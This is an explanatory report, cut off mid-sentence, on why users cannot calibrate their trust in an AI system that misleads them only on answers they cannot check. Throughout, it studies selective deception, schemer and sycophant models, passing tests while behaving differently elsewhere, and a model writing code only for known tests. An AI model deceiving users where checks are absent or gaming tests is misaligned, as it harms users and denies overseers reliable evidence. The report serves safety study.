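# Why users cannot calibrate their trust in a deceptive AI more capable than they are

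## Trust, reliance and what calibrating them means

Trust calibration means trusting an adviser or a machine as much as it deserves. People mostly do this by watching how often the advice turns out right, listening to the reasons given for it, and noticing whether the adviser or machine sounds sure or hesitant. According to an argument in AI safety, these methods would fail with an AI that is more capable than its users and misleads them only where they cannot check. In everyday use, such a system would look just like an honest one, so any good reason to trust it would have to come from something other than users' observations. One can accept this argument without believing that any particular system behaves this way.

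A self-employed translator who asks an AI assistant to help with her tax return can check part of what it tells her. She can add up the invoices herself and look up the filing deadline on the tax authority's website. She cannot easily check the advice that her spare room qualifies as an office, or that she would do better to spread the cost of a new computer over several years. An accountant could tell her whether the advice is right, but the fee might exceed the tax at stake. The tax authority might tell her if it ever audits the return, but if she has overpaid, probably nobody will. Such advice is uncheckable output, meaning that the user cannot establish whether it is correct, before or after acting on it, with the time and money she has. An accountant using the same assistant could check most of this advice, so whether output is uncheckable depends on the user as well as the answer.

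### Trust, reliance and calibration

Much of the current vocabulary comes from research on trust between people at work. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something that matters to the person, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". They studied trust partly because of the spread of self-directed teams, where managers can no longer watch employees directly and have to trust them instead.

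Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, extended the idea to autopilots, plant controllers and similar machines. They described trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automatic, will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something. Researchers on trust in AI use this definition most, according to Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) in *To Trust or Distrust AI*. For this report, it matters little whether trust is strictly an attitude or a willingness. A user trusts a system when she is willing to depend on its output even though she could be harmed if that output is wrong or misleading.

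Reliance is what the user does, for instance when the translator files the return as the assistant drafted it. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance because trust isn't the only thing that affects behaviour. An operator who trusts the automation may still leave it off because he doesn't have time to turn it on. The translator may doubt the assistant but use its figures anyway because the deadline is tonight.

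The distinction between trust and reliance is hard to maintain in experiments. In the "judge-advisor" design, which *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes as widely used, participants see an AI's recommendation and then give their own final answer. Researchers treat the rate of agreement as a behavioural measure of trust, alongside questionnaires. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers also separate calibrated trust from appropriate reliance in theory but measure both in largely the same way, by varying how trustworthy the system is and recording how much users rely on it.

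Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the system, and calibration is the match between the user's trust and that property. Lee and See, who credit the idea to work by Muir in 1987 and by Lee and Moray in 1994, drew calibration as a diagonal line on a graph of the user's trust against the machine's capability. The area above the line is over-trust, which leads people to use the machine where they should not. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The area below the line is under-trust, as in the paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

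A user's trust can match a system's capability on average and still be wrong in individual cases. Suppose the assistant is right on 95 percent of routine tax questions and 55 percent of questions about unusual deductions, and the translator asks equally many of both. She expects it to be right three times in four whatever she asks. Her trust matches the overall figure, but she wastes time rechecking routine answers and accepts deductions she ought to question. Her trust lacks specificity, Lee and See's term for how closely trust follows the particular functions of a system and its changes over time. They use "resolution" for a related quality, how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

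In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) argue that good decisions require a user to calibrate her trust case by case, and that she should do so by weighing the AI's chance of being right against her own. They estimated the user's chance by modelling how she makes decisions and applying the model to similar cases with known answers. In an experiment with 293 participants, interfaces that used both estimates led to more appropriate trust than an interface that used only the AI's confidence. The method requires a stock of cases that have known answers and resemble the one being decided.

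A lack of trust is also different from distrust. Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 participants watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and rate the systems on a standard questionnaire. Two separate scales, one for trust and one for distrust, fitted the ratings better than a single scale from distrust to trust. A user could therefore have no good grounds for either, and the argument about deceptive systems would put her in roughly that position.

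### Competence and alignment

Mayer and colleagues divided trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the set of skills that gives the trusted party influence in a particular domain, so a firm may trust an engineer to do an analysis but not to deal with an important customer. Benevolence is how much the trusted party wants to do good to the person who trusts it, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person who trusts finds acceptable.

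Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently. A highly skilled manager with a spotless reputation may still use a junior colleague's confessed mistake in whatever way most helps the company, and a well-meaning mentor who lacks the skills may damage the career he is trying to help. Mayer and colleagues also link benevolence to honesty. Persuasion researchers at Yale in the 1950s had judged a speaker's trustworthiness by his motive to lie, and Mayer and colleagues expect a benevolent person to have little such motive. Predictability alone does not amount to trust. If a boss always punishes people who bring him bad news, he is predictable, and for that reason nobody wants to bring him any.

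On the same account, people can form an early impression of integrity from word of mouth and observation from a distance, whereas evidence of benevolence builds up through dealings with the other party. An adviser who behaves well only where the client can check would make that evidence unreliable, since further dealings would reassure the client whether or not the adviser deserved it.

It is not obvious how to apply all this to a machine. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) observes that ability translates reasonably well, but that benevolence and integrity "sit uneasily with non-agentive software". Lee and See had already used different terms for automation, namely performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). They located purpose in the designers because automation itself "lacks intentionality". They also noted that two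 people who deal with each other are each aware of the other's behaviour and trust, and that how one sees the other affects what the other does. They found no such symmetry between a person and a machine. That was a fair description of an autopilot in 2004, but it does not fit a system whose answers vary with what the user is likely to be able to check.

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, combine benevolence and integrity into a single requirement, alignment. They argue that an AI assistant deserves trust if it is competent to do what it is supposed to do and aligned with the user's values and interests. Both conditions depend on the developers, who need the skill to build a competent assistant and the skill, motives and commitments to build an aligned one. A medical assistant trained on posts from a forum of laypeople may give compelling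 but unsafe advice, even though its developers did not intend it. A holiday assistant may seem to its user like a friend who knows her taste, but be designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for it.

The medical example could equally count as a failure of competence, because an assistant that has learned only from laypeople may have no better advice to give. To avoid this overlap, competence can be defined as a system's ability to give correct and useful output, and alignment as its disposition to use that ability as users and developers intend, including when nobody can check. The holiday assistant fails on alignment because it could find the better hotel but recommends another one.

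Manzini and colleagues also distinguish two senses in which trust can be justified: the user may have good evidence that the system is trustworthy, or the system may actually be trustworthy. Users have to rely on their evidence, which is why Manzini and colleagues want it gathered at three levels, from the design of the assistant to outside governance. Someone can therefore trust reasonably and still be wrong, as people often are about other people. The stronger claim about deceptive systems is that, for one kind of system, no amount of ordinary use would reveal the error.

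Manzini and colleagues report that some philosophers consider it a category error to speak of trusting machines. These philosophers hold that people can only rely on machines, because machines lack the motives and commitments that trust is about. The argument here applies to reliance too, since a translator who merely relies on her AI assistant is harmed just as much by misleading advice and needs the same evidence to avoid it.

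### What calibration studies measure

Most calibration research concerns competence alone. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) screened more than 1,000 papers and kept 96. Each study had to assess participants' trust, define or vary the system's ability (its reliability, for example), and compare the two. The survey rightly excluded studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation, because nobody can tell whether a rise in trust is an improvement without knowing how able the system is. Because the surveyors chose these criteria themselves, the survey cannot prove that no one has studied trust in a system's alignment, but it is good evidence that the field uses "calibration" to mean the fit between trust and ability.

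*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that follows the same pattern. The researchers showed 418 people in the United Kingdom 15 images of skin lesions each, along with an AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the regions that had influenced it. Calibration, defined as the distance between participants' ratings and the model's measured performance, did not improve steadily over the 15 cases. Of the introductions to the system that the researchers tested, only an explicit warning about its limitations had a reliable effect, and only on the ratings of single cases. The lack of improvement is unsurprising, because only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses and participants received no ground-truth feedback, that is, no information from outside the system about whether its answers were right.

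Where the errors came from matters more here. The researchers chose each set of cases to include both correct and incorrect predictions, and they drew nine of the fifteen at random from images the model had not seen in training. The model had no information about the participants, and nothing in the set-up made its mistakes more common where a given person would miss them.

Most work on calibration assumes, without stating it, that the system makes errors but that these errors are not aimed at the user. This is reasonable for an autopilot or an image classifier. The assumption is also important because it allows a user to treat the answers she has checked as a fair sample of those she has not.

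### Errors that fall where the user cannot look

The translator's assistant could go wrong in several ways. If it added up her invoices incorrectly, for example, she would notice and trust it less with sums, and perhaps with other things too. Calibration would then work as textbooks describe.

Or the assistant might understand the rules on home offices poorly because its training data contained few examples of them. Its advice would then be wrong, and it would be only bad luck that she cannot see the mistake. An accountant who tested the assistant on a sample of home-office questions would find the same weakness, since the errors do not depend on who is asking.

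Suppose, finally, that the assistant always gets sums and deadlines right but gives misleading advice only on matters the translator cannot check, because such advice serves a goal of the system or earned it reward in training. This is selective error, the only one of these failures that the argument concerns. Here, a system is deceptive if it systematically produces misleading output for either of these reasons. It can meet this definition without being conscious or even having a plan. Training itself could have produced the pattern if the people rating answers could not recognise bad advice on deductions and rewarded whatever sounded most helpful.

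In practice, the accidental and deceptive cases can look much alike. Questions that are hard for the user to check are often hard to answer as well, so an honest system's mistakes will also tend to occur where she can't detect them. If she became able to check some of these questions while they stayed equally hard to answer, an honest system would still make the same mistakes on them, but a deceptive system's selective errors there would disappear.

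"More capable than the user" covers several advantages, and a system can have one without the others. It may be better at the task, as when it knows more tax law than the translator, so that she cannot check some of its answers. It may be better at predicting what she can check, perhaps from the way she words her questions, and so better at recognising a question whose answer she already knows. It may also be better at persuading, so that she never feels the need to pay for a second opinion. Manner can matter a good deal in persuasion, and Manzini and colleagues cite research suggesting that human-like behaviour in a machine may even make up for low reliability in the eyes of its users.

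A pocket calculator is better than most people at arithmetic but has neither of the other advantages. A smooth salesman may know no more about the product than his customers do. Selective error depends most on the ability to predict what the user can check. An assistant that knew tax law very well but could not tell which answers the translator was able to check would sooner or later give her a misleading one that she would catch.

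## The argument step by step, with a worked example

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, asked readers of *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021) to imagine being eight years old and inheriting a trillion-dollar company. The child has no trusted adult to turn to and must hire an adult to run the company, invest the money and make the decisions a parent would make. Many people apply. The child cannot see CVs or speak to former employers, so they must choose using whatever interview or work trial an eight-year-old can think up.

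Cotra sorts the applicants into three types. Saints want to help the child. Sycophants will do whatever pleases the child now or follows the instructions literally. Schemers want control of the company for their own purposes.

The child could ask each applicant to explain a business strategy and choose the explanation that makes most sense to her. But an eight-year-old can't tell which strategies are good, so the job may go to a Sycophant whose bad plan sounds convincing, or to a Schemer who says whatever gets him hired. She could choose the adult whose decisions are most like her own. But an adult who really does decide like an eight-year-old will ruin the company, and a Schemer can pretend to until he is hired. Or she could put each applicant in charge for a while and compare the results. This can also favour the wrong person, as Cotra explained in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, because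 a Saint will admit to a bad quarter, while the others may hide theirs and look like better managers.

Cotra's child stands for the people who train an AI system and have little to go on except its outward behaviour. A user is in a similar position but has less control, because someone else has already chosen the system. A system counts as deceptive here if its misleading output earned reward in training, as with Sycophants, or serves a goal, as with Schemers.

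Cotra calls the analogy imperfect. She said in the interview that the main difference is that training starts with a random model and changes it in small steps, rather than picking the best of many finished candidates. Developers who understood this process much better might therefore steer it away from deceptive models. Users can't, because they receive the finished system. The story also leaves out any other adult who could help, whereas the translator with the tax return could pay an accountant if she had the money.

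### The premises

The argument's conclusion is that users cannot detect a capable deceptive system from behavioural cues, such as its past accuracy, explanations or tone. The argument has four premises.

1. Users learn about the system only from what they observe in use.
2. A deceptive system can show the same cues as an aligned one.
3. It can tell well enough which outputs will go unchecked, and it misleads only there.
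4. Nothing the user does within the interaction exposes it.

If all four hold, whatever the user sees is just as likely to come from a deceptive system as from an aligned one. So her probability that the system is deceptive should stay where it started, and any good reason to change it has to come from outside everyday use.

The first premise mostly describes a situation, and it doesn't apply to someone who has read a competent independent audit. It also leaves open where the user's starting probability comes from, which might be the developer's reputation or what she knows about how companies train such systems.

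The idea behind the second premise appears in a 2014 passage by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021). Bostrom considers testing a very capable AI in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaves well. He objects that friendly and unfriendly systems would both have reason to behave well there, since good behaviour would get them released.

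Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a formal version of the argument. A tester tries to infer whether a model is aligned from a finite set of interactions. Santos-Grueiro assumes that models can adjust their behaviour to signals correlated with being tested, and that there are two models which behave identically in every tested interaction but differently elsewhere. Both models are then equally likely to produce any given set of test results, so no rule for interpreting the results can tell them apart better than chance. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent has to cross a grid containing deadly lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but appear only half the time in real use. An agent that takes the safe route only when it sees guardrails would do as well in the tests as one that is always careful.

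The proof is short because the assumptions contain most of the conclusion. If two models match in everything the tester observes, the tester cannot tell them apart by observation. The theorem is still useful because it shows that collecting more results of the same kind would not help. It does not show how likely a given model is to have such a counterpart. Santos-Grueiro also says that behavioural tests are informative, since they can find faults and establish bounds on a model's behaviour within the range they cover. For a user, the tests are the answers she checks.

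The third premise requires the system to know something about the user. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows that the information a system has about whether it is being evaluated limits how much its behaviour can differ between evaluation and real use. A system with no such information must behave the same way in both, but a little information lets it behave somewhat differently, and weak signals may add up over time. Predicting a user's checks is harder in one respect. A test usually covers a whole session, but the translator may check one answer and not the next, so the assistant has to guess each time. Unpredictable audits would make guessing even harder.

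The fourth premise covers everything the translator might try, such as rephrasing the question, asking for reasons, or pretending to be an accountant. Each reply comes from the same system, and if she can't judge the original advice, she may not be able to judge its defence either. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith contrasts catching one's children in a lie with catching adults who are much smarter and better at strategy than oneself. He adds that deceptive systems would have an incentive to convince people that the problem of AI deception had already been solved. The fourth premise is probably the hardest to defend in full, because a liar has to keep a story consistent with itself and with every fact the listener knows.

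### A thousand answers

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes the conclusion exact. It is simplest in terms of odds. If the translator thinks there is a 10% chance that her assistant is deceptive, the odds that it is aligned are 90 to 10, or 9 to 1. The rule is then:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the system is aligned, divided by its probability if the system is deceptive. A ratio above 1 is evidence of alignment, a ratio below 1 is evidence of deception, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

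Suppose the translator gets 1,000 answers from the assistant and can check 300 of them. An aligned assistant would get 2% of the answers wrong, whether or not the translator could check them. A selective one would get 2% of the checkable answers wrong and 22% of the others.

| | Errors if aligned | Errors if selective |
|---|---|---|
| 300 answers she can check | 6 (2%) | 6 (2%) |
| 700 answers she cannot check | 14 (2%) | 154 (22%) |
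| All 1,000 answers | 20 (2%) | 160 (16%) |

In either case she can expect to find about six errors and estimate an error rate of 2%. The probability of finding exactly six is about 16% for both assistants, so the likelihood ratio is 1, the odds stay at 9 to 1, and her probability of deception stays at 10%. The same would be true if she had found three errors or ten, because any given count is as likely with one assistant as with the other. But if the assistant is selective, its error rate on the answers she can't check is eleven times her estimate.

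She can allow for this only by averaging over the two cases. With a 10% chance of deception, the expected error rate on unchecked answers is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 22% = 4%. That is twice the true rate if the assistant is aligned and less than a fifth of it if the assistant is selective. The average also depends heavily on her starting probability of deception. Starting at 1% would give 2.2%, and starting at 50% would give 12%.

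Much of the disagreement among AI safety researchers is about that starting probability. According to Cotra, optimists guess that rewarding honest answers where people can check them will tend to make a model honest elsewhere too, because general honesty is the easiest habit for training to find. Pessimists think training will find a Schemer more easily. The translator's 300 checks can't settle this dispute, but experiments on whether systems behave selectively might help.

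The example assumes that every deceptive system is good at hiding. Suppose instead that the translator's 10% probability of deception consists of 5% for a selective assistant and 5% for a clumsy one that gets 22% of all answers wrong. The clumsy assistant would make about 66 errors in the 300 checked answers, so finding only six practically rules it out. That leaves 5% for the selective assistant and 90% for the aligned one, so her probability of deception falls to 5 / 95, or about 5.3%. Further good results do not lower it. A good record is therefore some evidence against deception in general but none against selective deception, and the more capable the system, the less likely any deception is to be clumsy.

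### How exact the selection must be

Real systems make mistakes, and a selective assistant would presumably sometimes misjudge what the translator is going to check. Suppose it mistakes 1 in 100 of the checked answers for ones she won't check, and gets 22% of those wrong. Its error rate on checked answers is then

0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 22% = 1.98% + 0.22% = 2.2%

instead of 2%. Now her checks do carry information, and the question is how much. It is easier here to count the evidence in favour of deception, which means turning the likelihood ratio upside down. Each error she finds multiplies the odds of deception by 0.022 / 0.020 = 1.1. Each correct answer multiplies them by 0.978 / 0.980, or about 0.998.

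Multiplying thousands of such factors is awkward, but as Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explanation, points out, taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. In natural logarithms, an error adds 0.09531 and a correct answer subtracts 0.0020429. If the assistant is in fact selective, 2.2% of checks find an error and 97.8% do not, so the average gain per check is

0.022 × 0.09531 − 0.978 × 0.0020429 ≈ 0.0000989

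Evidence of 20 to 1 corresponds to a total of ln 20, or about 2.996, and dividing that by 0.0000989 gives about 30,300 checks. At ten checks a day, the translator would need more than eight years. Evidence of that strength would raise her probability of deception from 10% to 69%, since odds of 1 to 9 multiplied by 20 become 20 to 9. The 300 checks in the example would on average raise it only to about 10.3%.

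Even 30,300 checks might not be enough, because 20 to 1 is an average. In that many checks, a selective assistant would make about 667 errors and an aligned one about 606, but chance alone moves either count up or down by about 25. In about one case in nine, a selective assistant's results would look slightly more like an aligned assistant's than a selective one's.

The number of checks depends very strongly on how often the assistant misjudges:

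| Checked answers that the system takes for unchecked | Error rate on checked answers | Checks needed for expected evidence of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | No number is enough |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.02% | About 2.9 million |
| 1 in 100 | 2.2% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 20 | 3% | About 1,350 |
| 1 in 10 | 4% | About 380 |
| All (no selection) | 22% | About 9 |

As long as misjudgements are rare, a user needs roughly a hundred times as many checks if they happen a tenth as often. Somebody who checks 300 answers would therefore have a fair chance of becoming suspicious of an assistant that misjudges 1 in 10, but little chance of noticing one that misjudges 1 in 100.

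### A strong and a weak version

The strong version of the argument, that behavioural cues carry no information about whether a system is deceptive, holds only if all four premises are exactly true. The deceptive system's cues must match an honest system's perfectly, it must never misjudge what the user will check, and none of her questions can make any difference. Probably no real system meets this standard. A single systematic slip would move the likelihood ratio away from 1, and enough observations would then reveal the deception.

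In the weak version, the cues carry too little information to matter. It keeps the first premise but loosens the others, requiring only that the cues match closely, that the system misjudge rarely compared with how often the user checks, and that her questions fail most of the time. This is the version worth defending, but it depends on quantities that vary between users, so it can be true of one and false of another. The translator can't make thirty thousand checks, but a company that can collect results from a million users could.

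Her position could be worse than the table suggests. The calculation assumes she knows that an aligned assistant would get exactly 2% wrong. She doesn't, so a rate of 2.2% could equally come from an aligned assistant that is slightly less competent. A selective assistant that misjudged 1 in 100 checked answers could also compensate by getting only about 1.8% of the rest wrong, which would bring its overall rate on checked answers back to 2%.

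However, the calculation uses only whether each answer was right or wrong, and a misleading answer may look different from an ordinary mistake. Of the selective assistant's 22% error rate, 2 points are ordinary mistakes and 20 are misleading answers. If it misjudges 1 in 100 of the checked answers, then 1 in 500 of them is misleading, and the chance of catching at least one in 300 checks is 1 − 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 45%. One might be enough to reveal the deception if the translator could recognise it as misleading. She might notice, for example, that the wrong advice steered her towards a paid service. The figure of 30,000 holds only if misleading answers look like ordinary mistakes even to someone who has found out that they are wrong. The weak version therefore also depends on this assumption, which the premises don't include.

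In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra described a recognisable case in which a model asked to write a program looks up the tests developers will run and writes code that handles only those cases. A developer who finds this will not mistake it for an ordinary bug. She can penalise the model, and it will probably stop. But she can't tell from the improvement whether the model now does the work properly or is more careful to avoid being caught. In the 1,000-answer example, the more careful model has moved up the table towards the rows where no realistic number of checks is enough.

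The translator's checks are still useful. Six errors in 300 answers suggest that the assistant makes mistakes on roughly 1% to 4% of sums, deadlines and other checkable matters, and this estimate is equally good whether the assistant is aligned or selective. She can therefore calibrate her trust in its competence on those tasks without knowing whether it is aligned, as long as she keeps checking. If she stopped, a selective assistant that noticed would have no reason to keep those answers accurate.

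## What a good track record shows when answers go unchecked

Users have more reason to trust past accuracy than any other cue. An assistant can sound confident about anything, but it can't build a record of 300 correct sums and deadlines without getting them right. The argument's second premise is that a deceptive system could have the same record. Economists have studied the human version of this problem since at least the 1980s.

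### Friends and enemies

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a client who must decide whether to trust an adviser without knowing the adviser's motives. The adviser may be a friend, who wants what the client wants, or an enemy, who gains when the client goes wrong. The client can't find out by asking, because both would give the same answer, so he has to judge the adviser by how reliable he has been. This gives an enemy a reason to be reliable too. He builds credibility with accurate and valuable information, then lies when the stakes make it worthwhile.

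Suppose a client asks an adviser ten questions about money. The first nine concern £100 each and the tenth concerns her savings. After each answer she finds out whether it was honest, and after a single lie she never listens to him again. If the adviser is an enemy who gains whatever she loses, he does best to save his one lie for the tenth question.

The client knows that 60 of every 100 advisers are friends and 40 are enemies. She also knows that 25 of the enemies are impatient and will lie somewhere in the first nine questions, while the other 15 will wait. So 75 advisers reach the tenth question, which is about her savings, with a clean record, and 60 of them are friends. Her confidence in an adviser who gets that far has risen from 60% to 80%. Suppose she risks £100 for every percentage point of confidence above 50%. She would have risked £1,000 if the savings question had come first,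 but now she risks £3,000, so a patient enemy takes £3,000 instead of £1,000.

She is right to risk more on advisers with clean records, because they are more likely to be friends. But although the nine questions weeded out the impatient enemies, she now loses more if her adviser is a patient one. If all 40 enemies were patient, nine honest answers would leave her confidence at 60%, and she would risk the same £1,000 as at the start. A longer record therefore raises the damage only if it is partly informative, or if she believes it is.

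People seem to read too much into a good track record. In *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2016) had participants play a 20-round game in which one round counted for more than the others. In each round a sender reported a fact, and a receiver acted on the report and then learned whether it was a lie. Some senders were people who did better when the receiver decided wrongly, and the rest were machines that always told the truth. In the published version, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) report that about 25% of the time, the human senders told the truth until the key round and then lied. This tactic had a higher expected payoff than any other strategy they observed. Most receivers who had not yet caught a lie were no more cautious in the key round.

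Fully rational players would not behave like this. Ettinger and Jehiel fit the data better by assuming that three-quarters of the participants reason coarsely. Roughly, a coarse reasoner expects a hostile sender to be about equally likely to lie in every round, so a run of true reports convinces her that the sender can't be hostile.

One important difference between Sobel's enemy and a selective AI is that the enemy's lie comes to light. If the client never found out whether some of the answers were honest, an enemy could lie in all of those without waiting for the tenth question, and keep his credibility. Tergiman and Villeval (2020), in *The Way People Lie in Markets*, tested something close to this in a game where experts made announcements to investors, who could detect some lies afterwards while others remained deniable. When experts had a reputation to protect, they told fewer detectable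 lies but just as many deniable ones. Tergiman and Villeval conclude that people care more about being caught than about lying as such. The experts were human, but their behaviour was very close to selective error.

### When honesty works as a signal

Economists call an outcome separating if trustworthy and untrustworthy advisers behave differently, so the client can tell them apart, and pooling if they behave alike. Sobel's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2007) contrast messages that don't themselves affect the sender's payoff with the signalling that the economist Michael Spence studied, where the payoff depends on the signal itself. Employers can learn something about ability from a degree, for example, if less able people find it harder to get one. If everyone found it equally easy, anyone who wanted to look able would get a degree, and employers would learn nothing from it.

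A signal therefore separates the two types only if the untrustworthy one loses more by sending it, and enough more that imitation isn't worthwhile. Claims that anyone can make without losing anything can also be informative when both parties want the same thing, but the client is trying to find out whether they do.

In the example, honesty about a £100 question costs an enemy at most £100 and preserves his chance of taking £3,000, so patient enemies answer honestly, as friends would. If one of the early questions had put £5,000 at risk, an enemy would have lied then, and an honest answer would have been strong evidence that the adviser was a friend. A record is evidence of good motives only to the extent that it includes occasions when the adviser had more to gain from lying than from keeping the client's trust.

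The translator checked every answer in her record, so it includes none where a lie would have gone unnoticed. If her assistant had given her a false filing deadline, she would have looked it up and found the mistake. A selective assistant, which lies only when it expects not to be caught, loses nothing by getting deadlines right, so it would answer all 300 questions honestly, as an aligned assistant would.

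### Five conversations with an adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on what, if anything, people learn from a track record when nobody tells them which answers were right. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. About half their answers were right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again.

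The adviser was usually a language model (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth) instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could. The first four conversations established its track record. A helpful adviser argued for the correct answer in all four, a mixed one in two and an unhelpful one in none. In the fifth conversation the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often the participant switched to its answer. The researchers warned participants in their instructions that the adviser might not always be correct.

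| Experiment and adviser | Feedback after each answer | Persuaded by a helpful adviser | Persuaded by a mixed adviser | Persuaded by an unhelpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI, participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI, participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI, participant sure and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: AI, participant sure and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
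| 4: AI, participant sure | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: human, participant sure | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The first experiment had 123 participants and the second 128, all students at one American university. Because these were separate studies, the difference in results might have come from differences between the participants. The third experiment, with 420 students, removed this doubt by assigning feedback at random. About half of the students had conversations, and the others saw only a one-line hint naming an answer.

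With feedback, people followed the helpful adviser far more than the unhelpful one. Without feedback, the record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. Hints were much less persuasive than conversations, but with feedback, 25% of participants followed a hint from a helpful source and 6% followed one from an unhelpful source. This suggests that participants were mainly learning how often the source was right, not developing a relationship with it.

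In the third experiment, the last question was always one that the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Among participants who had received feedback showing that the adviser was right four times, 67% gave up their correct answer. This is very close to the moment in Sobel's theory when an enemy uses the trust it has built to deceive. Where participants had received no feedback on the same four correct answers, the adviser succeeded only 38% of the time. The planned tests did not single out this comparison, but the difference is in the direction that Sobel's theory would predict. Although feedback protected people from an adviser that was always wrong, it made them more vulnerable to one that had been right until the last question.

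Participants without feedback showed some discernment. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when they disagreed with an AI, it persuaded them 81% of the time if it was arguing for a true answer and 48% of the time if it was arguing for a false one. Yet those who had resisted the unhelpful adviser were no more sceptical of it in the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Similarly, the translator might leave a dubious deduction off her tax return without lowering her opinion of the assistant.

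The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. Of its 386 participants, all recruited online, 263 made the decisions and the others acted as advisers. Over all five conversations, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. A helpful record also benefited the AI more than the human advisers, as the last two rows of the table show. This does not prove that people trust machines more than experts, because the human advisers were ordinary participants with randomly assigned positions. About half the time they had to argue against their own answer, and some defended correct answers with invented facts, which probably did not help their reputations.

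Some earlier research found that people could judge advisers without feedback. Jones and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which participants guessed the dates of historical events and received numerical advice. An adviser who dated the American constitution to 1450 was obviously unreliable. In a 2021 study by Pescetelli and Yeung, people came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them, which works if the answers they share tend to be right. Jones and colleagues ruled out this second method by having the adviser agree with each participant on half of the first four questions, however accurate the adviser was. Both methods require the user to already know something about the answer. They would help against a careless adviser, but a selectively deceptive one is accurate on the questions where the user has that knowledge.

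One survey result bears on whether a misleading answer looks like an ordinary mistake even to someone who knows it is wrong, an assumption the translator's 1,000 answers left open. After the first experiment, participants rated on a seven-point scale how likely it was that the adviser's false statements were errors, and how likely that someone had instructed it to mislead them. The averages were 5.7 and 5.9 for the unhelpful adviser, and 4.3 and 4.2 for the helpful one. Evidence of wrong answers made participants suspect bad information and bad intentions almost equally.

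The experiments have several limitations. Five conversations in one session are a poor substitute for months of use, and participants earned nothing extra for being right. They got either complete, authoritative feedback or none, whereas the translator gets feedback on only some answers. The main limitation is that none of the advisers was selective. Each argued for its assigned answer, whatever the participant knew. An adviser that is always wrong should be easier to recognise than one that is wrong only on the hard questions, so participants' failure to recognise it without feedback is strong evidence for the argument. Their success with feedback is weaker evidence against it, because a selective system would do badly only on questions that never get feedback.

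### What visible errors do to trust

Jones and colleagues found that participants mostly began by trusting the AI adviser and stopped if they saw it fail. In the fourth experiment, the AI won 83% of its first disagreements, before it had any record. On the fairest comparison, four correct answers raised its success from 74% to 90%, but the increase was only marginal against a broader baseline.

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a visible failure damages users' trust. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated AI, each with a confidence score. They bet up to 10 cents on whether each answer was right and learned the result after every bet. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know or look up the answers. For one group, the AI's confidence was a reasonable guide throughout. Another group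 saw ten such answers, then five that were confidently wrong, and then 45 more normal ones.

The five errors lowered this group's bets to an average of about 5 cents, compared with 7 cents in the other group, and its bets stayed low even after a long run of normal answers. Participants also became worse at judging when the AI was right, with 78% of their bets correct compared with 89%. A single confident error had no statistically significant effect, but three did. Correct answers with low confidence scores also reduced trust, though less.

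Users can therefore react sharply to errors, provided that they find out about them. An error that nobody notices costs the system nothing.

### Checking less

Checking takes time, and after a long run of good answers it seems unnecessary. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) builds a mathematical model on this observation, defining trust as checking less often. Users and developers interact over several rounds, and over time both groups shift towards the strategies that have worked best. Developers supply either safe systems, which cost more to make, or unsafe ones, which may bring a penalty. Users can adopt the system without ever checking it, refuse to use it, or check every round and stop using it if it proves unsafe. They can also start by checking every round, then either check less often after a run of good results or stop using the system after a run of bad ones and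 check it again only occasionally.

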